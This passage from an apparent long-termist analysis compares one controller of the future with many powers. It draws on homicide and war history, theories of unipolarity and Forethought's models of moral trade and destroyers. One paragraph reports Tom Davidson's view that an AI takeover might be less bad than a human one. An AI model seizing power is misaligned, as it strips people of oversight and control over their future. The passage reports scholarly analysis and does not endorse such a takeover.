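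The national government was too weak to stop the wars. After years of heavy losses, local leaders and village courts regained control by settling disputes early and arranging compensation for the dead, and killings fell sharply. The colonial episode supports Hobbes, since an outside power stopped the wars and they resumed as it left. The later recovery supports Eisner's emphasis on trust, because it came mainly from institutions that the Enga already accepted. But those institutions could not guarantee peace, and in February 2024 a single clash in Enga killed dozens of men.

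### Killing by governments

Homicide statistics usually leave out the people rulers kill. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, roughly four times as many as died in battle. He attributed three quarters of these deaths to four regimes: the Soviet Union (62 million), Communist China (35 million), Nazi Germany (21 million) and Nationalist China (10 million).

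In *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (1995), Rummel found that the best predictor of the killing was how much power a government held, on a scale from democratic to totalitarian. The second best was how often it was involved in war or rebellion. Economic development, education and ethnic diversity did not account for the killing.

Historians dispute Rummel's totals. He blamed Stalin for about 43 million deaths. Timothy Snyder, drawing on archives that opened after the Soviet Union fell, estimated that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included. Tomislav Dulić found that Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia relied on inflated estimates. The totals also depend on when a famine counts as murder. In 2005 Rummel added to his total 38 million deaths from China's Great Leap Forward,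 which he had previously attributed to disastrous policy.

Even if the true number of deaths was half of Rummel's estimate, twentieth-century governments may have killed people at about the same rate as medieval Europeans killed one another. The world's population averaged a little under three billion over Rummel's period, so his 169 million deaths come to about 70 per 100,000 people a year. Half that rate is 35, close to Eisner's average of 41 for private killings in fifteenth-century Europe.

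Pinker quotes Matthew White, who studied the hundred worst atrocities in history and concluded that "Chaos is deadlier than tyranny". More of them resulted from the breakdown of authority than from its exercise. But White was counting atrocities, and a few very powerful governments can still account for most of the deaths. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) helps reconcile the two findings. She studied genocides and political mass murders since 1955 and found that almost all of them happened during or soon after wars, revolutions or the collapse of a regime. In those circumstances, autocracies were more likely than democracies to commit them, so an autocrat fighting to establish control is especially dangerous.

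Imposing central rule sometimes involves mass violence. German forces in South West Africa killed perhaps 65,000 of some 80,000 Herero after the Herero rose against colonial rule in 1904. Stalin's government took control of the Soviet countryside by forcing peasants onto collective farms, and the famine that followed in 1932 and 1933 killed millions. A homicide series that begins once the government is secure leaves out these deaths. An assessment of whether a single controller would reduce conflict loss has to count them, because such a controller might gain power through similar violence.

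### Rulers without rivals

Every state in these studies had neighbours, and some of its internal peace depended on foreign enemies. Bronze Age kings sent their fighters against foreigners. In New England, homicide fell steeply between 1630 and 1800 without better policing or stronger courts. The historian Randolph Roth, whom Eisner quotes, links the fall to solidarity among the colonists as they fought Native Americans and the French and turned against their own Catholic king. A ruler of everyone would have no outsiders to unite people against, and might be tempted to find enemies among the subjects instead.

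Neighbours also ended some of the worst killing. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years, and stopped because Vietnam invaded. The Allied armies ended the Holocaust. If no foreign army had existed, the killing would have continued, and Rummel's totals for such regimes would be incomplete. People could also flee from a state, which gave a ruler who needed their taxes and labour a reason not to drive them away, but a controller whose machines did all the work would not have that reason.

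A single controller with enough AI inspectors might keep the peace better than any past government, preventing almost all private violence without needing anyone's trust. Italian policemen could not watch every street, so their failure to stop knife fights shows little about what complete surveillance could do. But the same inspectors would make the controller's own violence much harder to resist, and Rummel's evidence suggests that this is the greater danger. Pinker, who thinks Hobbes was right about violence, prefers liberal democracy, which he describes as "a Leviathan just strong enough to keep its citizens from killing each other".

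## Empires, dominant states and war

Hobbes accepted that kings would stay armed against one another. An empire puts one ruler over lands that would otherwise belong to rival kings, so the history of empires is more directly relevant to the case for a single controller than the history of homicide. But only a few empires lasted long enough to compare with regions that stayed divided.

### China and Europe

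A single government ruled all of China proper, the farmland south of the Great Wall, for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Western Europe is almost the same size, but after Rome fell nobody ruled a large part of it for more than a few decades. Europe had 114 independent states in 1300, while fewer than 80 ruled all or part of China over the whole period. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) uses this contrast to study the savings and risks of unity.

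Wars between settled states were more common in Europe than in China, and Europeans paid for them through taxes. In 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, about five times China's 11.8 grams. Some of that money went to peaceful uses, so the difference overstates what China saved on weapons, but it also leaves out what European armies burned and looted.

Ko and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which a continent is a line with a frontier at each end. Without an outside threat, two rival states on this line still arm against each other, which is pure waste. An empire arms only against outsiders, and only enough to keep its subjects from revolting, so it may leave some of them unprotected. The rivals protect at least as much territory, because the armies they build against each other can also fight invaders.

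An empire also has to defend frontiers that are far apart. In the model, an army gets weaker with the square of the distance from its capital, and its cost rises with the square of its size. Suppose the territory is a line 1 unit long with a frontier at each end, and an army loses strength equal to 4 times the squared distance. An emperor in the middle needs an army of 2 to have a strength of 1 at both frontiers (2 − 4 × 0.5²), at a cost of 4. Two kings, each a quarter of the way in from a frontier, need armies of only 1.25 (1.25 − 4 × 0.25²), at a total cost of about 3.1. If only one frontier is dangerous, the emperor can move the capital towards it, as Chinese rulers did. But adding a second army of equal strength does not solve the problem, because empires with two comparable military centres either behaved like separate states or split. A ruler of many galaxies would have the same difficulty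 on a far larger scale.

When China's defenses failed, the whole country could collapse. Ko and colleagues count five wars before 1750 that each killed more than five million people in China, and two in Europe. China's population fell by about 30 million, nearly a third, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol conquest. After the Roman Empire, the only comparable fall across Europe came from the Black Death.

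It is hard to tell how much unity contributed to this. China lay next to the steppe, and nomads or people of nomadic origin took part in all of its worst early wars. Ko and colleagues argue that this threat is also why China united, and estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance of unity in the long run. The same enemies may have caused both the empire and the disasters. Counting wars also exaggerates the contrast, because historians may record the fighting across one collapsing empire as a single war, but the same amount of fighting among a dozen kingdoms as several.

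Population figures provide somewhat better evidence that unity mattered. The populations of China and Europe fluctuated about equally before 400, when both had empires, and from 400 to 600, when both were divided. They diverged only after China reunited and Europe did not. But these estimates are rough and 50 to 200 years apart.

### Conquest and civil war

Most empires began with wars of conquest, and any account of the peace that followed should include them. Plutarch wrote that Julius Caesar's campaigns in Gaul killed a million people and enslaved another million. He probably exaggerated, but Gaul was only one of the provinces that Rome took by force. From about 27 BC to AD 180, the Roman peace spared most of the Mediterranean from wars between states, but it did not prevent a civil war in AD 69 or three large Jewish revolts. In the fifty years after 235, more than twenty emperors held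 power, and most of them died violently.

Japan offers stronger support for unity. After more than a century of war among its lords, Tokugawa Ieyasu won a decisive battle in 1600 and destroyed his last rivals at Osaka in 1615. Apart from one large rebellion in the 1630s, Japan then had almost no war until the 1860s. But the Tokugawa shoguns did not have sole control, since more than 200 lords kept their own lands, taxes and soldiers. The shogun kept them obedient partly by making them spend every other year in his capital and leave their families there as hostages when they went home. Unification also had victims abroad. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had subdued the lords before Ieyasu, sent their armies to invade Korea in 1592, and the war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

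Few wars between states have killed as many people as China's worst civil wars. In 755 An Lushan, a frontier general, turned his army against the Tang dynasty. The census counted 53 million people that year and 17 million in 764, after the revolt. Pinker treated the missing 36 million as deaths, but many of them were probably alive in places that officials could no longer reach. Matthew White estimates that 13 million died. The leader of the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864) was a failed examination candidate who believed he was the brother of Jesus. Most estimates put the deaths at 20 to 30 million, though some demographers put the population loss above 70 million. No invasion from the steppe set off this war, so China's dangerous neighbours cannot explain it.

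Unity may therefore bring fewer but larger catastrophes. On linear values, only the total loss matters. A divided region that loses 1% of its output to war every year for 300 years loses as much as a united one that has 290 years of peace and then loses 30% a year for ten years. But the large catastrophe is worse if people can't recover from it, and they are less likely to recover when no neighbouring state has escaped the damage.

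However, wars within states are not always larger. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports 38 wars between states since 1946, averaging about 93,000 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, averaging about 21,000. In total, about 3.5 million people died in battle in wars between states and 4.0 million in civil wars. Civil wars also tended to become less intense once they were very large, while wars between states could keep escalating. But most of these civil wars were in countries with a small share of the world's people, and a civil war under a single controller could involve everyone. The Taiping Rebellion may be a better guide, because about a third of humanity lived in China at the time.

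### One superpower among many states

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States became the only great power, a situation political scientists call *unipolarity*. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. No other state could hope to win a contest for world leadership, so none would start one. The United States also had the means and the motive to calm disputes among other states, which would do better to side with it than to oppose it. He thought the main danger was that the United States would stop taking part.

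Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) objected that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. The table gives his figures and adds a last column, which divides the length of each period by its number of wars.

| Period | Great powers | Share of great-power years at war | Wars involving a great power | One such war every |
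| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1816–1945 | About six at a time | 18% | 33 | 3.9 years |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 3 | 14.7 years |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 4 | 5.5 years |

A *great-power year* is one year of one great power's existence, so a calendar year with six great powers contains six great-power years. By Monteiro's measure, which uses great-power years, the period with one great power was easily the most warlike. Measured in calendar years, wars involving great powers were most frequent when there were several and least frequent when there were two. Neither measure includes wars among smaller states or the number of people who died.

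Wohlforth made a similar complaint in *Article Review 17* (2012). He called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan", and argued that on nearly every other measure, including a person's risk of dying in war, unipolarity was the most peaceful system ever. He is right that deaths matter more than the number of years one country spends at war. But the low death rate during those two decades doesn't show that American dominance kept the peace, because nuclear weapons, trade and the spread of democracy could also have done so.

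A narrower version of Monteiro's claim has firmer support. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) examined American interventions from 1776 to 2019 and found that they became significantly more frequent after 1990. The researchers add that this may be true of the dominant state but not of the whole system.

Monteiro argues that small states lose their protectors when only one great power remains. A small state threatened by one of several great powers can turn to another. Without that option, a state that distrusts the dominant power has to accept its demands or build up its own weapons, and the dominant power may attack to stop the build-up. If the dominant power withdraws instead, the other states may fight among themselves. However, Monteiro excludes empires and any power strong enough to control how all other states behave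 abroad. The United States could not dictate to Russia or China, which had nuclear weapons, so for the purpose of judging the case for a single controller, the world was still multipolar.

A dominant state might also help by providing common goods. According to *hegemonic stability theory*, which grew out of Charles Kindleberger's work on the Great Depression, the world economy needs one leading state to keep it open and stable. In the earlier example of a common border that cost 10 to guard, none of the ten equal powers would pay alone. If guarding the border saved one large power 12, that power would pay even if the rest contributed nothing. Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to war. He expected a dominant state to keep order until a rival caught up, which would make a great war likely.

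Duncan Snidal replied in 1985 that a few large states can share the burden just as well, and Robert Keohane argued that institutions can outlast the state that set them up. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, attributes the peace among developed countries since 1945 to a growing aversion to war rather than to American power.

The theory also implies that a peace based on dominance lasts only as long as the dominance. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) suggested that the American lead could last, provided the United States accommodated China's economic growth. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (2025) describes a world already moving towards two great powers. *The Unipolar Delusion* (Gvalia and Lebanidze, 2026) argues that American officials accept this change but still act as if nobody could challenge the United States. Powell identified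 this kind of shift in power as dangerous, and a single controller would avoid it only by never declining.

### Has war declined at all?

Anyone who credits a dominant power with keeping the peace must first show that there was more peace than chance would produce. Pinker and others describe the decades since the Second World War as a *long peace*. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this idea against 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, which he defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every six years from 1823 to 1939 and about every thirteen years from 1940 to 2003.

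Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, keeping the date of each war and drawing its size at random from the historical list. In 62% of them, there was a period of 64 years with as few large wars as the real long peace. Long quiet periods are common even if the danger is constant, because wars vary enormously in size. Half of them caused fewer than about 8,000 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused more than 16 million. The long peace would have to continue for about another century before it counted as a real change by the usual statistical standard. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War is 43% per century.

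*Forecasting*, a 2020 review of forecasting methods, takes the same side and cites work by Cirillo and Taleb for the view that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically meaningful. Two analyses from 2026 disagree. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* finds that the pattern of battle deaths changed at an identifiable date. *Pi-Change* also finds support for a decline in the deadliness of large conflicts, but its algorithm started with 1914 and 1939 as likely turning points, so it is weaker evidence that those years were special. Clauset's result rules out only a dramatic decline and is compatible with a modest one.

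Clauset also counts deaths without adjusting for population. He points out that dividing by the world's population nearly always makes war appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. This is a fair objection to using deaths per person to test whether states have become less warlike. But conflict loss is a share of what exists, so Pinker's deaths per person are more relevant to it.

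In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked at how often states start conflicts rather than how many people die. He found that the rate rose for nearly two centuries and fell only after the Cold War. He attributes the changes to international orders, which are groups of states that follow common rules. Members of the same order rarely fight one another, but different orders often clash, as the Western and communist ones did. A review in the online magazine Law & Liberty reports that he found the most peace when a single order prevailed, as it did after the Cold War and under the Concert of Europe, a system of consultation among the great powers after Napoleon's defeat. The Concert had no ruler, so a shared order evidently does not require one.

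Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) records 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, or roughly 3 in every 100,000. A supporter of Wohlforth could point out that conflicts between states multiplied as American dominance faded. But PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, lists the United States among the countries in a chain of linked confrontations in the Middle East, so the dominant state was also fighting. The other 57 conflicts took place within countries that already had a government.

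### What rivalry produced

Rivalry between states may also have produced much of the wealth and knowledge that war puts at risk. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's failure to rebuild the Roman Empire made modern economic growth possible. Rulers who suppressed useful ideas for long risked falling behind their rivals, and thinkers or merchants persecuted in one state could move to another. When Portugal turned Columbus down, he found a sponsor in Spain. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, there was no other Chinese ruler to continue them.

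Ko and colleagues suggest another way unity could have slowed growth. Before printing and computers, much technical knowledge existed only in people's heads, so a population collapse could destroy in decades what had taken centuries to learn. They conjecture that China's repeated collapses kept interrupting its progress, while Europe's many states made it unlikely that all of them would collapse at once. Division can't have been enough, since India was divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first. Fighting one another also taught Europeans how to conquer other peoples.

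Even a small effect on growth can outweigh large losses from war. If war and arming consume 10% of a divided continent's output every year, but rivalry makes its output grow a tenth of a percentage point faster, what remains will overtake a united continent's output after about 105 years. This matters less for the far future, because such growth ends once there is no useful technology left to invent. Ord has estimated that each year of delay puts only about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach, so a ruler who delayed progress by a thousand years would lose almost nothing. The serious danger is that a ruler stops progress altogether, or never finds out that a better way of living is possible.

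No empire has had the power to hold back the whole world. The Tokugawa shoguns banned nearly all foreign travel in the 1630s and allowed only limited trade, and Japan fell far behind in shipbuilding and weapons. American steam warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate fell fifteen years later, and within two generations Japan was an industrial power. A single ruler with permanent control of everything might be safe from a rebellion like An Lushan's, but there would be no outsiders from whom the subjects could learn what they had missed.

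## What is gained when more people's values count

A ruler with no outsiders to learn from would decide alone what to do with 20 billion galaxies. But most people's values may be badly wrong, so sharing the decision might not help. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the right values, value is linear in resources, and whatever everyone else does is worth nothing. If a lottery gives all the galaxies to one person, the best possible future has a one in 10,000 chance, so the expected value is 0.01% of the maximum. If 10,000 randomly chosen people get equal shares and never trade, on average one of them has the right values and uses a ten-thousandth of the galaxies well. The expected value is again 0.01% of the maximum.

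A small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. But it is also more likely to contain an unusually high share of such people, as a reader called OscarD pointed out in a comment on Forethought's summary of *Convergence and Compromise*. Concentrating power therefore only makes the outcome more variable, unless the first few percent of power held by people with the right values do more good than the next few. MacAskill replied that he had this argument in mind when he listed concentrated power as an obstacle.

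On views with a ceiling, the first few percent matter more, even if nobody trades. If two million galaxies were enough to reach the ceiling, it would take only one person with the right values among the 10,000, and the chance of at least one is 63%. But Moorhouse added that such views tend to be more sensitive to bads than to goods, and more power holders may mean more people who produce something terrible. On linear values, more power holders help only if they do something together that they would not do separately.

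In its 2026 essay on moral diversity, Forethought models three ways this could happen and one way extra power holders could do harm.

### Trade with people who want little

The essay divides power holders into three types. *Bodhisattvas*, a name borrowed from Buddhism, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings, and the essay treats their values as correct. *Rivals* also want as many galaxies as they can get, but for incompatible purposes, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. *Easygoers*, the large majority, want a pleasant society in the Milky Way and care little about other galaxies.

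Everyone then bids for galaxies at an auction. The easygoers push up prices in and around the Milky Way, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of attainable value. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, it achieves roughly none.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single ruler chosen at random still gives an expected value of 0.01%. With 10,000 power holders, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them wants the distant galaxies. If so, bodhisattvas get half of those galaxies on average, so the expected value is 43%. The expected value levels off at 50% with about 100,000 power holders. Without trade, it would stay at 0.01% regardless of the number of power holders.

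An easygoing ruler could also give the distant galaxies away and lose almost nothing he cared about. But his subjects would have nothing to offer him in return, and he might fear that anyone who received a billion galaxies would use them to challenge him.

Forethought estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to doing good, 10% to 50% of those might reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of those might start with the right intuitions. The result is between one person in a million and one in four. If each tenfold step in this range is equally likely, each tenfold increase in the number of power holders adds about the same value, until the gains level off at 100,000 to a million power holders.

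The result depends just as much on the number of rivals. If one person in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the expected value never rises above 0.1%, and a few dozen power holders are enough to reach nearly all of that. An earlier guess by Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, implies about this many rivals. They suggest that if one person in 10,000 has the right values, so does about one in 1,000 of those with roughly linear values. For both figures to be right, a tenth of all people must have roughly linear values, and nearly all of them would be rivals. On this guess, trade among many power holders multiplies the expected value by ten, compared with a factor of 5,000 in the more hopeful example.

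Wealth might turn easygoing people into rivals. Once they have everything they need, they may turn to wants that they can never fully satisfy, such as collecting galaxies, and these wants need not be generous. Forethought notes that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of what they would earn from a 5% return.

If two people with linear values agree to create beings who are both blissful and free, even a perfect compromise will only double what each could achieve alone. A hundredfold gain would require something a hundred value systems all considered nearly ideal. Having similar values doesn't help. Two people who care most about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

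Trade also requires a society that permits it, and a majority could ban the things a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to the ban on the drug MDMA in most rich countries, even though someone who cares only about pleasure might consider it one of the best things money can buy.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Having many power holders could help even if nearly all of them were rivals, provided they shared some values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that no one wants enough to pay for alone.

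Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with happy civilisations. Everyone values a galaxy of their own copies at 1 unit and a galaxy of happy civilisations at a thousandth of a unit, and nobody values anyone else's copies. If they act separately, they all make copies, and each gets 1 unit. If they all agree to create happy civilisations, each gets a million galaxies, each worth a thousandth of a unit, for a total of 1,000 units. A group of only 1,000 people would gain nothing by agreeing, and a single ruler with the same tastes would fill every galaxy with copies of himself.

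If each person values their private good N times as much as the shared one, the deal is worthwhile when there are more than N people. Forethought guesses that N could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. On that guess, adding power holders again helps until there are about a million.

But everyone has a reason to cheat. Someone who secretly kept their galaxy for copies would gain 1 unit and lose only a thousandth. If nobody can enforce the deal, a million owners will use their galaxies as selfishly as one ruler would. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for, and warns against a world of millions of independent states. Advanced technology may make voluntary deals easier, but it would also create new ways to avoid contributing. For example, people could alter themselves to stop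 caring about the shared good.

The argument also depends on how people's wants grow with their wealth. Suppose each person wants one galaxy for private use and after that cares only about the shared good. A single ruler of a million galaxies would keep one and use the other 999,999 for the shared good. A million people with one galaxy each would keep them all unless they could enforce a deal to contribute, and even then they might not value the shared good enough to give up their own galaxies. Other people may give a fixed share of their resources to good causes regardless of how much good it does, as many donors do today. If that share is 5%, the shared good gets 5% whether there is one owner or a million.

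A single ruler might also provide shared goods because of acausal reasoning, as in the example of the two copies of an AI in sealed rooms. If very many minds like his exist beyond any possible contact, his choosing happy civilisations over copies of himself is evidence that many of them are doing the same. He values their happy civilisations but not their copies of themselves, so by his own values he gains much more than he gives up. Forethought notes that this would work even for a world dictator and would leave no room for cheating. But the ruler would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that enough distant minds think as he does.

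The goods that people have in common may not be the best ones. People might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave most of space empty. They may also prefer a deal with fewer people. Suppose a nationalist values a benefit to the nation a hundred times as much as a benefit to everyone, and one billion of the world's ten billion people belong to that nation. A deal with the other nationalists includes only a tenth as many people, but it is worth ten times as much to this person as a deal with the whole world. And if long reflection leads people to completely different values, they will have no shared goods to pursue together.

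### Arguing with equals

A dictator's values may also suffer because nobody dares to argue with him. His companions depend on him, and his AI advisers may flatter him. Forethought expects most of the benefit of disagreement to come from the first ten to a hundred power holders. If the staff of an AI company and a president's officials seized power together, they might correct some of each other's mistakes, but only if they kept talking to each other and didn't withdraw into separate circles of friends and agreeable AIs.

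More power holders also make it more likely that someone speaks up for an unusual idea. Suppose most people believe that only conscious experience matters, but would care about another kind of good if they heard a strong case for it. A powerless person could make that case, but might lack the AI labour to develop it or be afraid to press a ruler too hard. A power holder might instead have AIs build the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. The essay calls such a person a *superreflector* and gives a rough guess that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people are like this. If the rate is one in 1,000, a group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly will. One superreflector is enough to champion rare ideas, so this benefit levels off at about 10,000 power holders.

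The argument is stronger for a few dozen power holders than for thousands. A ruler could order AIs to provide honest criticism, but many rulers would not want it. Rivals with highly persuasive AIs might also spread whatever ideas were most contagious. OscarD hoped that a few people who seek the good would gradually influence the rest. Moorhouse agreed that this could work if better views were more persuasive on average, but worried that some bad ones might spread more easily.

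### One person who ruins everything

A larger group of power holders is also more likely to include a *destroyer*, someone willing to cause one of the catastrophes that a single actor might be able to start. A destroyer might want the destruction itself, as a settler with locust values would, or might threaten it to extort concessions. In the model, one destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 power holders has a 99% chance of containing none, while a group of a million has a 37% chance.

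The table combines this with the earlier example, in which bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000.

| Power holders | Expected value without destroyers | Chance of no destroyer | Expected value with destroyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 99% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 37% | 18% |

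With these numbers, the best group size is about 27,000 members, which gives an expected value of 48%. A small group is unlikely to include a bodhisattva, so the future is worth little and a destroyer has almost nothing to ruin. Once the group probably includes a bodhisattva, each new member mostly adds the risk of a destroyer. Forethought offers a "wild guess" that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. On that guess, it finds that growth beyond about 10,000 power holders does more harm than good.

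According to the essay, one person probably could not do this much damage, because others would probably see the danger and demand commitments they could verify before letting anyone leave the solar system.

The model also assumes that every power holder can act alone, but the benefits of counting more people's values don't require this. A million voters can each own galaxies, trade them and pay taxes for shared goods without any of them having access to a weapon that could destroy the universe.

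### How many would be best

Forethought concludes that the best number of power holders is about 10,000 to a million, if they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living people do. The gains from trade and shared goods continue up to about a million, while the best number in the other two models is about 10,000.

These figures depend heavily on guesses about how common bodhisattvas, rivals and destroyers are and how much people care about shared goods, none of which anyone has measured. The essay suggests that dropping the assumption of linear values, or counting the unfairness of concentrated power and the character of the people who obtain it, would probably favour more power holders than the models do.

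Real power holders are also likely to be more alike than the models assume, especially in small groups. In the earlier example, a hundred people with independent values have about a 1% chance of including a bodhisattva, but if they were colleagues with identical values, the chance would be 0.01%, the same as for one person. The problem may be less serious when power is spread more widely, for instance among everyone who owns capital.

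In these models, the loss depends on how few people end up with power. If rising inequality left only ten million people with real power over the future, almost nothing would be lost under the models of trade, shared goods and reflection. If a coup reduced the number from 10,000 to one, the expected value in the first example would fall from 43% to 0.01%. The essay therefore treats AI-enabled coups by small groups as a more urgent problem than growing inequality of wealth.

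### Who ends up in power

It is optimistic to assume that a single ruler would be chosen by lottery from all living people. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on cruel and manipulative personalities, predicts that people in powerful positions will behave malevolently more often than others, partly because malevolent traits help people gain and keep power. Suppose 1% of people would enjoy filling galaxies with suffering, and they are 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize control. The chance that the ruler is one of them is then about one in six, compared with one in a hundred under a lottery.

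Selection also breaks the equality in expected value between one ruler and many who never trade. If people with the right values are only a tenth as likely as others to seize power, the expected value under one ruler falls from 0.01% to 0.001%, while an equal split among randomly chosen people stays at 0.01%. Large groups aren't random samples either. Owners of capital, for example, differ from everyone else in more than their wealth, but a group of a million is more likely than a single ruler to include some people with the right values.

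Seizing power might select for bad character less strongly than it has in the past. Someone who takes over with the help of AI may need technical foresight more than a talent for intimidation. People who care only about outcomes have reason to seek power even if the outcomes they want are good. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson suggests that ruthless people often behave badly because it helps them get ahead. A ruler with secure power and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone. But security and wealth would not restrain a ruler who acts out of sadism or revenge, or make an indifferent ruler want the best future.

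Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, because AIs are less likely to be vengeful or sadistic and developers can reward them for kindness during training. But if an AI seized power, its training would have failed in some way. He regards a takeover as strong evidence that the AI was never reliably cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad, since people may have taught it good values without teaching it not to seize power. He also worries that future AIs will learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, and might then use much of the future for things that humans don't value.

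## When avoiding conflict outweighs narrower values

A single controller would probably waste less on conflict than many powers would, but it would also act on a narrower set of values. A simple inequality shows how large the saving has to be to make up for the narrower values.

### The break-even formula

Let *s* be the share of attainable value that one controller would reach if there were no conflict, and *m* the share that many powers would reach. Both are averages over everything that might happen, including who the controller turns out to be. The remaining inputs are losses:

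- *L* is the fraction of *m* that many powers waste through war, arming and racing, and *L₁* is the fraction of *s* that one controller wastes in holding on to power.
- *x* is the share of all resources that the many powers use to carry out threats.
- *k* is how much worse a unit of harm is than a unit of good. Threats that use 1% of resources therefore cost *k* points of attainable value.
- *c* is the expected cost of the transition to one controller, also in points of attainable value.

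One controller is better if

*s*(1 − *L₁*) − *c* > *m*(1 − *L*) − *kx*

### If conflict only wastes resources

Suppose nobody carries out threats, the controller wastes nothing and nothing is lost in the transition. One controller is then better if *L* is greater than 1 − *s*/*m*. If *s* is 1% and *m* is 10%, one controller is better only if conflict wastes more than 90% of what the many powers would have achieved. If *s* is 8% instead, the threshold falls to 20%.

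In Forethought's more hopeful example of moral trade, a randomly chosen ruler achieves 0.01% on average and a large group achieves 50%. Conflict would have to waste more than 99.98% of what the group achieves before one ruler was better. If one person in ten is a rival, trade raises the expected value only tenfold, and the threshold falls to 90%. If the powers never trade, one ruler and many have the same expected value before any waste (*s* equals *m*), so any waste makes a ruler chosen by lottery better. Even without trade, the threshold is 90% again if people with the right values are only a tenth as likely as others to seize power.

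The other two losses raise the threshold further. When *s* is 8% and *m* is 10%, a controller who wastes a tenth of what he could achieve raises the threshold for *L* from 20% to 28%. If the transition also removes two percentage points, the threshold rises to 48%. When *s* is only 1%, a transition that removes one percentage point cancels everything the controller would have achieved, so one controller could be better only if the many powers produced a future worse than nothing.

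A transition can also do great harm by risking extinction. *Introducing Better Futures* gives an illustrative case in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future achieves 10% of attainable value. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would then do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction. But if a single controller brought about that improvement, and the struggle to install one reduced the chance of survival from 80% to 64%, the expected value would remain 8% of what is attainable.

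### A little harm matters more than a lot of waste

The result is very different once threats do serious harm. If *m* is 10%, *x* is 1% and *k* is 10, executed threats subtract ten points, leaving the many powers with roughly nothing even if they never fight a war. Waste alone would have the same effect only if it destroyed everything they achieved.

This is because most resources in such a future do little good anyway. Wasting 1% of them lowers the future's value by a tenth of a point, since on average they would have produced only a tenth of the good they could have. Using the same 1% to carry out threats lowers it by ten points, a hundred times as much. Even when harm weighs no more than good, the loss is one point, ten times as much as from waste. MacAskill calculates that such threats would lower the value by only two points, but he assumes that everyone else puts their resources to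 the best possible use. In a future worth 10%, the loss is 1.1 points, which is 11% of everything achieved.

These figures assume that threateners know how to do the worst possible harm with their resources. If they can do only a tenth of that harm, *k* is a tenth as large.

The table gives the smallest loss that would make one controller better, assuming the controller does no harm and loses nothing to conflict or the transition. The *L* column is for the case with no executed threats, and the *x* columns are for the case with no waste.

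| Assumption about values | *s* | *m* | *L* needed | *x* needed if *k* = 1 | *x* needed if *k* = 10 | *x* needed if *k* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The controller's values are nearly as good | 8% | 10% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| The controller's values are much narrower | 1% | 10% | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Many powers trade, but rivals are common | 0.01% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 0.009% | 0.0009% |
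| Many powers trade, and rivals are rare | 0.01% | 50% | 99.98% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

The waste needed depends on the ratio of *s* to *m*, while the harm needed depends on the difference between them. In both middle rows, many powers would achieve ten times as much as one, so the waste needed is the same. But the harm needed is a hundred times smaller when rivals are common, because there is so little good to outweigh. Someone who expects the future to fall far short of its potential, whoever is in charge, should therefore worry much more about executed threats than about wars and races.

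### Using the published estimates

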